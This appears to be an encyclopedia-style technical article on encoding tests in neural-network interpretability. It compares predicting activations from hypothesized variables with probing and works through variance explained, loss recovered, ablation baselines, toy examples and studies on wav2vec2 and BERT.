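# Predicting network activations from hypothesized variables as an interpretability test

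## What an encoding test of a network is

An encoding test checks a claim about what a neural network represents. A researcher claims that the network's internal state represents certain variables, such as the grammatical category of the current word or the identity of a speaker. The researcher then predicts that state from the variables alone and measures how much of it the prediction gets right. The test is used in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. The field's more common tool, the probe, does the reverse and predicts the variables from the internal state.

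### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list that a layer computes for one input is called an activation. It is a vector, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and 100,000 inputs give 100,000 points. Researchers use an encoding test to find out which properties of the inputs account for where the points lie.

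Most current language models are transformers, which work on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture. An embedding turns each token into a vector, and a stack of blocks then processes the vectors. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Finally, the unembedding converts the last vector into scores for the next token. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running total, called the residual stream, is at any depth the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

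Because layers add to the residual stream, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. A prediction of a residual-stream activation therefore has to account for everything that earlier layers have left there, including information that no later layer uses. The individual coordinates also need not mean anything. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so researchers usually match a variable to a direction in the space rather than to a single coordinate.

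### Two directions

Let $X$ stand for the activations over a set of inputs and $Y$ for the values of the hypothesized variables on the same inputs. A probe learns a map from $X$ to $Y$, while an encoding model learns a map from $Y$ to $X$. Either can be a linear regression, and in both cases the researcher should score the map on inputs not used to fit it.

Neuroscientists used both encoding and decoding for years before researchers applied the distinction to artificial networks. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2010), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, compared the two for functional magnetic resonance imaging, which records a signal that depends on blood oxygen in many small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels. Their example of decoding is a 2003 study in which Cox and Savoy showed people pictures of objects such as birds, chairs and garden gnomes, and trained classifiers to name the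 category from the pattern of voxel activity. Their example of encoding is a 2008 study from their own laboratory, in which Kay and others described natural photographs with a large set of Gabor wavelets, filters that each respond to a striped patch of one orientation and scale at one place in the image. They fitted a linear regression from the wavelets to each voxel, and then predicted the voxels' responses to photographs that were not used in the fit.

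Naselaris and colleagues argue that the choice between encoding and decoding hardly matters if the question is only whether a brain region carries any information about a variable, because a prediction that beats chance in either direction answers it. Decoding is better for questions about behaviour, because researchers can compare a decoder's guesses about the stimulus or task with the subject's own responses. Encoding is better for testing which of several sets of variables a region represents, because every encoding model of a voxel predicts the same quantity and the models' errors can be compared directly. When Naselaris and others reanalysed the photograph data in 2009, the wavelet model predicted responses well in early visual areas, while a model built from scene categories did so at later stages of visual processing.

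They also make the stronger claim that only encoding can give a complete functional description of a region. Even if a researcher decodes one set of variables perfectly, the region may carry others, and there is no limit to how many more sets the researcher could try. An encoding model that explains all the variance except noise is a complete description.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, are more cautious about both encoding and decoding. They argue that successful decoding shows that information is present in a format the decoder can exploit. If the decoder is linear, a downstream neuron could extract the information with a weighted sum. Decoding reveals little about how the information got there. An encoding model that predicts responses from stimuli runs in the same direction as the brain's processing, so it can serve as a theory of the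 computation. Yet they call explaining significant variance "a very low bar", since even a bad model can clear it with enough fitted parameters. They recommend fitting several models and comparing the share of the explainable variance that each accounts for.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, applied the distinction to machine learning, where nearly all probes had been decoders. They write that a decoder shows whether $Y$ is predictable from $X$ while ignoring every other source of variation in $X$, and that an encoder shows how much of the variation in $X$ the set $Y$ explains. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained decoding probes on wav2vec2, a network that processes recorded speech. The probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy but the phone (the speech sound being uttered) with only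 70.3%. The two tasks have different labels, and a high score means only that the information is available, so these results don't show that the speaker shapes the activations more than the phone does. To compare the contributions, Shen and colleagues predict the activations from all the variables together and record how much the error grows when they leave one out.

Neither an encoding nor a decoding regression shows what the network does with a variable. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that, without a causal manipulation, nothing guarantees that decoded information is necessary for the task. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their encoding regressions, which they describe as observational.

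An encoding model's errors are easier to interpret in networks than in brains. Brain scans are noisy, so even the best possible encoding model cannot predict them perfectly, and researchers have to estimate the best achievable accuracy. A trained network with no random step in its computation produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so any prediction error comes from the variables or the form of the map, not from measurement noise.

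### Variance explained and loss recovered

The usual score for an encoding model compares its squared error with the squared error of a trivial guess. Let $x$ be an activation, $\hat{x}$ its prediction and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation over the dataset. Then

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

A model that always outputs the mean scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and a model worse than the mean scores below 0. Researchers also call this score $R^2$ or the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Shen and colleagues report the unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$.

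The formula sums the errors over all coordinates before dividing. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also pools the coordinates, but its numerator uses the variance of the error instead of the mean square. The two versions agree unless the error has a nonzero mean, which the variance subtracts out. Computing a separate $R^2$ for each coordinate and averaging them can give a very different number.

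Variance explained treats every part of the activation according to its size. A network may not. To find out whether a prediction keeps what the network needs, a researcher runs the network, replaces the activation with $\hat{x}$, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and records the loss. For a language model the loss is normally the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The raw loss is hard to interpret, so the usual score places it between two reference points:

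$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{predicted}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the loss of the unmodified network, $L_{\text{predicted}}$ the loss when the prediction replaces the real activation, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ the loss when the researcher destroys the information in the activation. A score of 1 means the prediction does as well as the real activation, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the destroyed one.

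The score therefore depends on how the researcher destroys the information. There are three common ways:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to the zero vector.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset.
- Resampling ablation sets it to the value the network computed on another input, drawn at random.

Researchers usually use zero ablation as the baseline for sparse autoencoders, models that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines loss recovered relative to this baseline, so an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the same baseline.

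The objection to zero ablation is that zero may be a value the network never meets. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but concedes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing an activation deletes the information it carried about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. The replacement can also "spoof" the later layers, either by making them treat the input as a different input or by giving them a combination of values they never saw in training. This extra damage raises $L_{\text{ablated}}$, which raises the loss recovered by every prediction.

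Li and Janson measured the size of the extra damage in the small language model GPT-2, on the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object. They replaced single attention heads and MLP blocks with the constant that hurts the model least, and compared the result with the usual ablations. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss only 11.1% as much as zero ablation did, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Mean ablation came closest to pure deletion, but two thirds of its effect was still spoofing.

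A baseline doesn't have to involve the activation. *Causal scrubbing*, which tests hypotheses by swapping activations between inputs, uses as its baseline the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the outputs. Researchers also differ on what the loss should measure. Li and Janson measure how far a damaged model's predictions are from the intact model's, while the sparse-autoencoder papers measure how well the damaged model predicts the text itself.

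### A worked example

Suppose a network's inputs have two independent properties, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. At some layer the activation is $(3a, b)$. The next layer outputs only the second coordinate, and the loss is the squared difference between that output and $b$. The intact network always outputs $b$, so its loss is 0.

A linear probe recovers both variables with 100% accuracy by dividing the first coordinate by 3 to get $a$ and taking the second coordinate as $b$.

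Predicting the activation from each variable distinguishes the two. The mean activation is $(0, 0)$, and the coordinates have variances 9 and 1, for a total of 10. Given only $a$, the best prediction is $(3a, 0)$, which misses the second coordinate and has a mean squared error of 1. Given only $b$, the best prediction is $(0, b)$, which misses the first coordinate and has a mean squared error of 9. Putting each prediction into the network, with mean ablation as the baseline, gives these results:

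| Variables used | Predicted activation | Variance explained | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $(0, 0)$ | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| $a$ | $(3a, 0)$ | 90% | 1 | 0% |
| $b$ | $(0, b)$ | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| $a$ and $b$ | $(3a, b)$ | 100% | 0 | 100% |

$a$ explains nine times as much of the activation's variance as $b$, but $b$ recovers all of the loss and $a$ recovers none. Both scores are correct, because most of the variation in the activation comes from $a$ and the next layer ignores $a$. If the coefficient on $a$ were 30 instead of 3, $a$ would explain 99.9% of the variance and still recover none of the loss. Averaging a separate $R^2$ for each coordinate would give $a$ and $b$ 50% each.

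The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. Suppose the second coordinate were $b + 5$ and the next layer subtracted 5 before its output. The network would compute the same function, and the variance explained would not change. But zero ablation would now make the network always output $-5$, at an average loss of 26. The prediction from $a$ alone, $(3a, 5)$, still has a loss of 1, so its loss recovered rises from 0% to 96%, although it contains no information about $b$. With the mean as the baseline, it stays at 0%.

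Resampling distorts the original example in a similar way. A random replacement has the wrong sign of $b$ half the time, and each wrong sign gives a loss of 4, so the ablated loss is 2. Relative to that baseline, the prediction from $a$ scores 50%, and so does a constant prediction of $(0, 0)$, which uses no variables. The distortion disappears if the researcher also builds the prediction by resampling, taking the activation from a random input with the same value of $a$. The loss is then 2 and the score is 0%.

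A perfect score doesn't settle whether $a$ and $b$ are the right variables to describe the activation. Define $s = a + b$ and $d = a - b$. Since $3a = 1.5(s + d)$ and $b = 0.5(s - d)$, a linear encoding model built on $s$ and $d$ also explains 100% of the variance and recovers 100% of the loss. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for reading a model's success as confirmation of the particular variables in it. They add that penalizing the size of the regression weights, as is standard in such models, narrows the choice between equivalent sets of variables without settling it. Naselaris and colleagues claim that a model which explains all the explainable variance gives a complete list of the features a region represents, but it gives only one of many lists that would fit equally well.

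A hypothesis about a network's activations can succeed or fail on three separate criteria: how much of the variance in the activations it explains, how much of the downstream loss it recovers, and whether its variables are the ones the network uses.

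## When predicting activations is stricter than probing, and when it is not

If a set of variables predicts a network's activations almost perfectly, a probe can usually recover those variables too. But a probe can also recover a variable that accounts for very little of the activation, so predicting activations is usually the stricter test. It stops being strict when the variables come close to identifying the input, or when the researcher lets the map from variables to activations take any form.

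### The best score a set of variables can reach

Write $h$ for the activation, $v$ for the list of hypothesized variables, and $g(v)$ for any function that predicts $h$ from $v$. Among all such functions, the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[h\mid v]$ has the smallest squared error. It is the average activation over all inputs that share the same values of $v$. To see why it wins, split the error of an arbitrary $g$:

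$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h-g(v)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h\mid v]\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbb{E}[h\mid v]-g(v)\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes, because within a group of inputs that share $v$ the deviations from the group's mean average to zero. What $g$ adds to the error of the conditional mean is a square, so it can't be negative. The law of total variance divides the variance of $h$ into a part within the groups and a part between their means, and the highest possible score follows:

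$$R^2_{\max}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h\mid v]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\mathbb{E}[h]\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance that remains among inputs with the same $v$. A researcher with enough inputs for each value of $v$ could measure it without fitting a model. In the earlier example, where the activation was $(3a, b)$, inputs that share $a$ still differ in $b$, which leaves a variance of 1 out of 10. No function of $a$ can therefore explain more than 90% of the variance.

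Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies the same formula to probing. The best $R^2$ for a target $T$, given information $O$, is $1-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T\mid O)]/\mathrm{Var}(T)$. For a probe, $O$ is the activation, so the ceiling depends on how much the variable differs among inputs that share an activation. If no two inputs produce the same activation, then all properties of the input are functions of the activation, and a flexible enough probe can recover them whether or not the network uses them. Predicting activations from a variable has no such guarantee, because inputs with the same value, such as the thousands with a noun in the current position, can have different activations.

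An artificial language shows the difference. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a five-layer transformer on sentences generated by a tree of symbols. A root symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on until there are 32 tokens. Each symbol takes one of 32 values and can expand into eight different pairs. The tree behind each sentence is known, so its 63 nodes can be the variables in a regression that predicts the activations.

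After the first layer, at the second token, the parent of the opening pair accounts for 99.1% of the activation's variance. Eight of the 256 possible opening pairs share each of the 32 parents. Those eight must have nearly identical activations, so the layer has discarded most of what distinguishes them. A linear probe for the parent could not have shown this. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that with 256 opening pairs and 768 dimensions, even a layer with random weights makes every function of the pair linearly readable.

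### What each direction implies about the other

Suppose the activation is exactly a weighted sum of the variables, $h = Wv$, with one column of $W$ for each variable. If $W$ has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, then

$$v=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top h .$$

This is a linear probe, and it recovers every variable perfectly. If the fit is only approximate, so that $h = Wv + e$, the same probe has a total mean squared error of at most $\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. For example, if the activations have a total variance of 10, the fit explains 99% of it, and $\sigma = 1$, the probe's total mean squared error is at most 0.1.

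The rank condition matters in practice because a regression can give a variable a coefficient of zero without making the fit worse. If the activation is $(3a, 0)$, a linear model built on $a$ and $b$ explains 100% of the variance, yet no probe can recover $b$. A perfect score for a list of variables therefore doesn't show that the activation depends on each of them. To check this, the researcher has to drop the variables one at a time, as Shen and colleagues do.

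A probe can recover a variable that predicts the activations poorly, because it needs only some direction from which it can read the variable and can ignore the rest of the activation. In the third layer of the tree-language network, a linear probe can recover the variable behind the first eight tokens almost perfectly ($R^2$ close to 1), even though that variable explains no more than about 10% of the activation's variance.

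Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brains. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticize the "decoder's dictum", the idea that decoding information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. For example, brain-scan classifiers read the direction of motion more reliably from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, although most cells in MT encode motion direction and fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. A bias in how the scanner's signal varies across the cortex may explain the result. They conclude that researchers rarely know which information a classifier uses. This objection partly applies to encoding regressions, which also find correlations, but a variable that the classifier picked up from a slight bias would explain only a small share of the variance.

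### More variables than dimensions

There is one common situation in which a hypothesis passes the encoding test and fails the linear probe. Take a layer with two units and three variables, each either 0 or 1. Assign the variables the directions

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),$$

which are three arrows of length 1 set 120° apart, and let $h = v_1w_1+v_2w_2+v_3w_3$. A linear encoding model explains 100% of the variance. But three columns in two dimensions can't have full column rank, and these three add up to zero. An input with all the variables on gives the activation $(0,0)$, and so does an input with all of them off. No probe of any kind can tell the two apart. If the variables are independent and each is on half the time, the best linear probe recovers 67% of the variance of each variable, and a probe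 with no restriction on its form recovers 75%.

However, $v$ can be recovered exactly from $h$ if the variables are sparse enough that at most one is on at a time. The activation is then either zero or one of the three arrows. The product $w_i\cdot h$ equals 1 for the active variable and $-\tfrac12$ for the other two, so computing the three products and setting negative results to zero gives $v$. A linear function can't do this without the step that removes negative values, because $w_1=-(w_2+w_3)$, so any linear function that is zero on $w_2$ and $w_3$ is also zero on $w_1$.

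A network uses superposition when it stores more variables than it has dimensions, and the sparse dictionaries that researchers train on language models assume that it does. Under that assumption, a failed linear probe doesn't refute a hypothesis that predicts the activations well. The 100% score doesn't show that the three variables are the right ones either. The two differences $v_1-v_3$ and $v_2-v_3$ also predict the activation perfectly, because $h=(v_1-v_3)w_1+(v_2-v_3)w_2$, and a linear probe recovers both of them. Any reason to prefer three sparse variables to two dense ones must therefore come from something other than the variance explained.

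### How a high score becomes easy

Because networks have no measurement noise, researchers can measure and manipulate their variables "with perfect precision and accuracy" (Geiger, Ibeling et al., *Causal Abstraction*, 2025). But this may also make a perfect score trivial to achieve. If $v$ is the input text itself, each group of inputs that share $v$ contains only one activation, so the variance within groups is zero and the conditional mean explains 100% of the variance.

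Scoring an encoding model on new inputs rules out only some of the models that predict activations without explaining them. A lookup table from texts to activations fails because it has no entry for a new text. But the network's own earlier layers would score perfectly, since they compute the activation from any text, and using them as the encoding model would explain nothing.

In the tree-language network, predicting activations is trivial at the first position. The network has read only one token there, so that token's identity explains 100% of the activation's variance in every layer, as it would in a network with random weights.

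Variables that recode the right ones can also score well. Neuroscientists showed this in a simulation using the numbers from 0 to 99,999. They treated the 17 binary digits of each number as the activity of 17 voxels, and fitted a linear regression to predict them from the number's five decimal digits. On numbers that the regression had not seen, its prediction was closer to the correct binary pattern than to about 70% of the test patterns, on average, compared with 50% by chance. The regression worked, even though binary notation doesn't contain decimal digits, because both notations depend systematically on the same number. Since the five decimal digits determine the number, a map with no restriction on its form would have scored 100%.

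Correlation between variables has a similar effect. If an activation depends only on the current word, grammatical category will still explain some of its variance, because words in the same category have something in common. Putting the variables into one regression corrects this, because each variable's coefficients then depend only on the part of it that the other variables cannot predict (the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem). Cagnetta and Acevedo work through the case of an activation that encodes only the first token. The token's parent in the tree correlates with it, so a linear probe for the parent scores above zero. Across their network, probes recover 11–23% of a parent's variance wherever the activation encodes its children. The joint regression gives the parent a coefficient of exactly zero, but only because it includes the first token. If the researcher leaves the token out, the parent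 gets a nonzero coefficient even though the activation does not encode it.

Nobody can list every competing variable, so it also helps to test an encoding model on a different kind of data. Kriegeskorte and Douglas rank encoding results by how far they generalize. Predicting new measurements of the same stimuli is easiest, predicting new stimuli from the same population is harder, and predicting stimuli from a different population is harder still. An encoding model fitted on newspaper text and scored on computer code would lose any accuracy that came from correlations found only in newspapers.

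### Linear, additive and interacting maps

Restricting the map is the main way to keep an encoding test strict, and the restriction is part of the hypothesis. Give the activation from the earlier example a third coordinate:

$$h=(3a,\;b,\;0.5ab).$$

The three coordinates have variances of 9, 1 and 0.25, for a total of 10.25. The product $ab$ is uncorrelated with $a$ and with $b$, so the best linear prediction of the third coordinate is zero, and a linear model explains $10/10.25$, or 97.6%, of the variance. An additive model, $f(a)+g(b)$ with any functions $f$ and $g$, does no better, because a straight line fits any function of a two-valued variable exactly. A model with an interaction term can fit a separate vector for each of the four combinations of $a$ and $b$, so it explains 100%.

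An additive model gives each value of a variable its own vector, so it differs from a linear model when the variable has more than two values. Suppose $c$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability and one coordinate of the activation equals $c^2$. A linear function of $c$ explains none of that coordinate's variance, while an additive model explains all of it.

When researchers claim that a network represents $a$ and $b$, they usually mean that the two variables contribute additively, with each one's contribution unaffected by the other's value. A model with interactions drops this assumption, and its size grows quickly with the number of variables. For 20 two-valued variables, an additive model has 21 vectors to fit, and a fully interacting model has 1,048,576, one for each combination of values. Most combinations then occur in one input or none, so the model is close to a lookup table.

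Cagnetta and Acevedo know every variable that generated the data for the tree-language network. These 63 node variables include all 32 input tokens, so an unrestricted map from them would explain 100% of the variance in every layer. The test is informative only because it requires the prediction to be a sum of single-node contributions. The first layer passes, since the best such sum misses at most about 2% of the variance. In the third layer, the best sum misses at most 5% where one variable dominates the activation, but up to about 45% where variables from several levels of the tree are present together.

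As in the earlier example, the small part of the activations that a model fails to predict may be the part the network uses. If the layer after $(3a, b, 0.5ab)$ uses only the third coordinate, the additive model recovers none of the loss.

### Why variance explained and loss diverge

Some calculus shows which errors are expensive. Let $p(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the rest of the network assigns to output $y$ when the activation is $h$, and suppose the researcher replaces $h$ with $h+d$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the output distribution moves. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the original distribution, of the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one:

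$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log p(y\mid h)-\log p(y\mid h+d)\right].$$

Expand $\log p(y\mid h+d)$ to second order in $d$. The probabilities sum to 1 for every $h$, which makes the first-order term average to zero, and what remains is

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,d^\top F d,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h)\,\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h)^\top\right].$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the activation. It is large in directions where a small change in the activation strongly affects the output, and zero in directions that have no effect on the output. In a language model, the activation at one token affects the predictions at that token and all later ones, so $F$ is the sum of the matrices for those predictions.

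Unexplained variance is proportional to the average of $d^\top d$, so it replaces $F$ with the identity matrix and weighs errors in every direction equally. Suppose a network has two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers yes or no, with log-odds of yes equal to $2h_2$, so that $h_1$ has no effect. At $h_2=0$, the Fisher matrix has a 1 in the diagonal entry for $h_2$ and zeros elsewhere. An error of 10 in $h_1$ adds 100 to the squared error but doesn't change the output, while an error of 0.1 in $h_2$ adds only 0.01 to the squared error but changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Variance explained and KL divergence rank encoding models in the same order only if the models' errors fall in directions to which the output is about equally sensitive.

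The approximation is accurate only for small errors. In the yes-or-no network, an error of 1 in $h_2$ produces a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, where the formula gives 0.5, and an error of 3 produces 2.3 nats, where the formula gives 4.5. Fisher information also changes from one input to the next. To measure the effect of a large error, the researcher has to run the network with the predicted activations.

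KL divergence from the original output differs from the loss on real text. In the KL divergence, the first-order term in the activation error vanishes because the average is over the model's own predicted distribution. Real text follows a different distribution, so the term may be nonzero there. A wrong prediction of the activation can then lower the loss by accident, but it can't make the KL divergence negative.

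The Fisher formula also shows that variance explained depends partly on arbitrary scaling. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of $(3a, b)$ by 10 and the next layer divides it by 10 again. The network computes the same function, but $a$ now explains 99.9% of the variance. The value of $d^\top Fd$ doesn't change, because $F$ shrinks in the stretched direction by the same factor as the squared error grows. The accuracy of an unregularized linear probe doesn't change either. A defender of probing can fairly say that predicting activations puts all variables on a common scale only by using whatever units the network stores them in.

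### Whether better probes can do the same work

Much of the case for predicting activations from variables is that ordinary probes have two faults. A flexible probe may learn the task itself, and a probe for one variable may be detecting another. Both faults can be addressed while still predicting variables from activations.

A sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe relies on this ability by training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. If the real task is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it keeps in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing the word-tag pairs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy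 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units tagged 97.3% correctly but also scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered tagging accuracy by a tenth of a point. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get part of their accuracy from recognizing the word.

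Two later papers object to control tasks. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), fixed random labels make the task rather trivial and unlike language. A word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best model only memorizes each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels and that any success must therefore come from the probe. But each label is a function of the word, which the activations do encode. High control accuracy may therefore reflect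 how easily a probe can identify words from the activations as much as how flexible the probe is.

More recent control tasks test whether a probe relies on a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state (copying it into another run of the model) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

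Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with the correlated variable by training one probe on a baseline, such as the embedding of the current word, and another on the baseline together with the activation. The difference in performance measures what the activation adds to the baseline. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word embeddings, subtracting the baseline's score from that of a probe trained on the activation alone made part-of-speech information seem to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embedding fades, while the rest persists much deeper into the network.

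A joint encoding regression does the same when it drops grammatical category but keeps word identity. Both methods also depend on the choice of map. Hewitt and colleagues define usable information relative to a family of functions and treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how a network stores a variable. If the family contains all functions, any two activations that are one-to-one recodings of each other are equally informative. An unrestricted encoding map becomes trivial in the same way.

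We can test these remedies on the $(3a, b)$ example. Its four possible inputs act as the vocabulary, and the control task gives each one a random binary label. A linear classifier can fit 14 of the 16 possible labelings and gets three of the four inputs right on the other two, so its average control accuracy is 96.9%.

| Measure | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Selectivity against the control task | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
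| Conditional probing gain, given the other variable | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance explained | 90% | 10% |
| Loss recovered, against mean ablation | 0% | 100% |

The low selectivity correctly reflects that almost any labeling of four inputs is easy to learn. But neither control tasks nor conditional probing separates $a$ from $b$, because both measure how well a probe can recover a variable, and a probe recovers $a$ and $b$ equally well. The last two rows, carried over from the earlier example, do separate them. Shen and colleagues make a related argument for encoding over conditional probing, which is that one regression controls for several properties at once.

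Comparing conditional gains across datasets also requires knowing the largest gain possible on each. Garg trained transformers to estimate an effect from several noisy studies whose true effects differ by an unknown amount, and probed them for the combined precision of the studies. When the test data shifted so that noise within each study dominated, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The most that any method could have recovered from the data also fell, so the smaller gain does not by itself show that the network's representation had deteriorated. To account for this, Garg took the probe's gain over the score available from the reported noise levels alone and divided it by the largest possible gain. On this scale, the probe recovered 78% of what was available before the shift and 82% after it.

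A fourth remedy is to penalize large weights in the probe, which brings probing closer to encoding. For a single variable $v$, let $c$ be the vector of covariances between $v$ and each coordinate of the activation, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activation. An encoding regression predicts that the activation moves along $c$ as $v$ changes. An ordinary linear probe reads $v$ along $\Sigma^{-1}c$. A ridge probe, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights, reads $v$ along $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}c$, which turns towards $c$ as $\lambda$ grows.

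For a single variable, a probe with a ridge penalty chosen by intervention may find much the same direction as an encoding regression. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that in a finite sample, even a direction the network never uses has some small covariance with the variable, and that an unpenalized probe magnifies this covariance where the activations vary little. The paper chose the penalty by intervening on the network and checking the effect. The resulting probes were largely faithful to what the network used, and they pointed in directions of high variance. A probe like this still doesn't estimate how much of the activation the researcher's full list of variables leaves unexplained.

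## Regressing activations on variables chosen by the researcher

The simplest encoding tests of real networks use regression to predict recorded activations from hypothesized variables, without changing anything inside the network. Published studies differ mainly in what they predict: all coordinates of a layer, distances between its activations, a single neuron's activation, or what an earlier regression left unexplained.

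### Comparing groups of variables

Shen and colleagues call their version an Encoding Probe. They applied it to BERT, a transformer that processes text, and to three versions of wav2vec2, which has 12 transformer layers and activations of 768 numbers. The base version learned from 960 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. Another was trained further (fine-tuned) to transcribe speech. Shen and colleagues made the third by fine-tuning the base version to identify speakers.

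They sorted the variables into five groups, using only the last two for BERT:

- Acoustics consists of 25 measurements of the sound over 20 milliseconds, including pitch and loudness.
- Phonetics gives the probability of each phone at that moment, as estimated by a separate program.
- Speaker has one yes-or-no variable for each person in the recordings.
- Syntax covers the word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence, its depth in the parse tree, its position and the sentence length.
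- Lexicon is a list of 100 numbers from fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every context.

wav2vec2 computes one activation for each short slice of audio, called a frame. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 15 non-silent frames per recording, about 230,000 in all, and about 180,000 word pieces for BERT. They fitted a ridge regression on 80% of these and computed the unexplained variance on the other 20%. Then they refitted it without each group in turn to see how much the unexplained variance rose. When they repeated this for two of the networks with ten other random samples, the rises hardly changed: the 95% confidence interval was less than 0.002 wide. Every speaker appears in both the fitting data and the test data, because a yes-or-no variable for an unknown speaker would be useless. The speaker results therefore apply only to voices the regression has already met.

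In both the base and transcription networks, removing the speaker variables worsened predictions of the activations less than removing the acoustic or phonetic variables did. The speaker variables contributed even less in the transcription network than in the base network. In the transcription network's upper layers, phonetic variables also contributed more and acoustic variables less than in the base network's, as one would expect after training to transcribe words the same way whoever says them.

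In the speaker-tuned network, by contrast, removing the acoustic or phonetic variables made almost no difference from about layer 7 upward. In layers 9 to 12, the full set of variables explained nearly all the variance, but the regression explained almost none without the speaker variables.

Shen and colleagues probed wav2vec2-base for the speaker and for phones, and which property looked better encoded depended on the layer. At layer 12, the speaker probe reached its best accuracy, 94.5%, while the phone probe reached 46.3%. At layer 9, the phone probe reached its best accuracy, 70.3%, while the speaker probe reached 63.6%.

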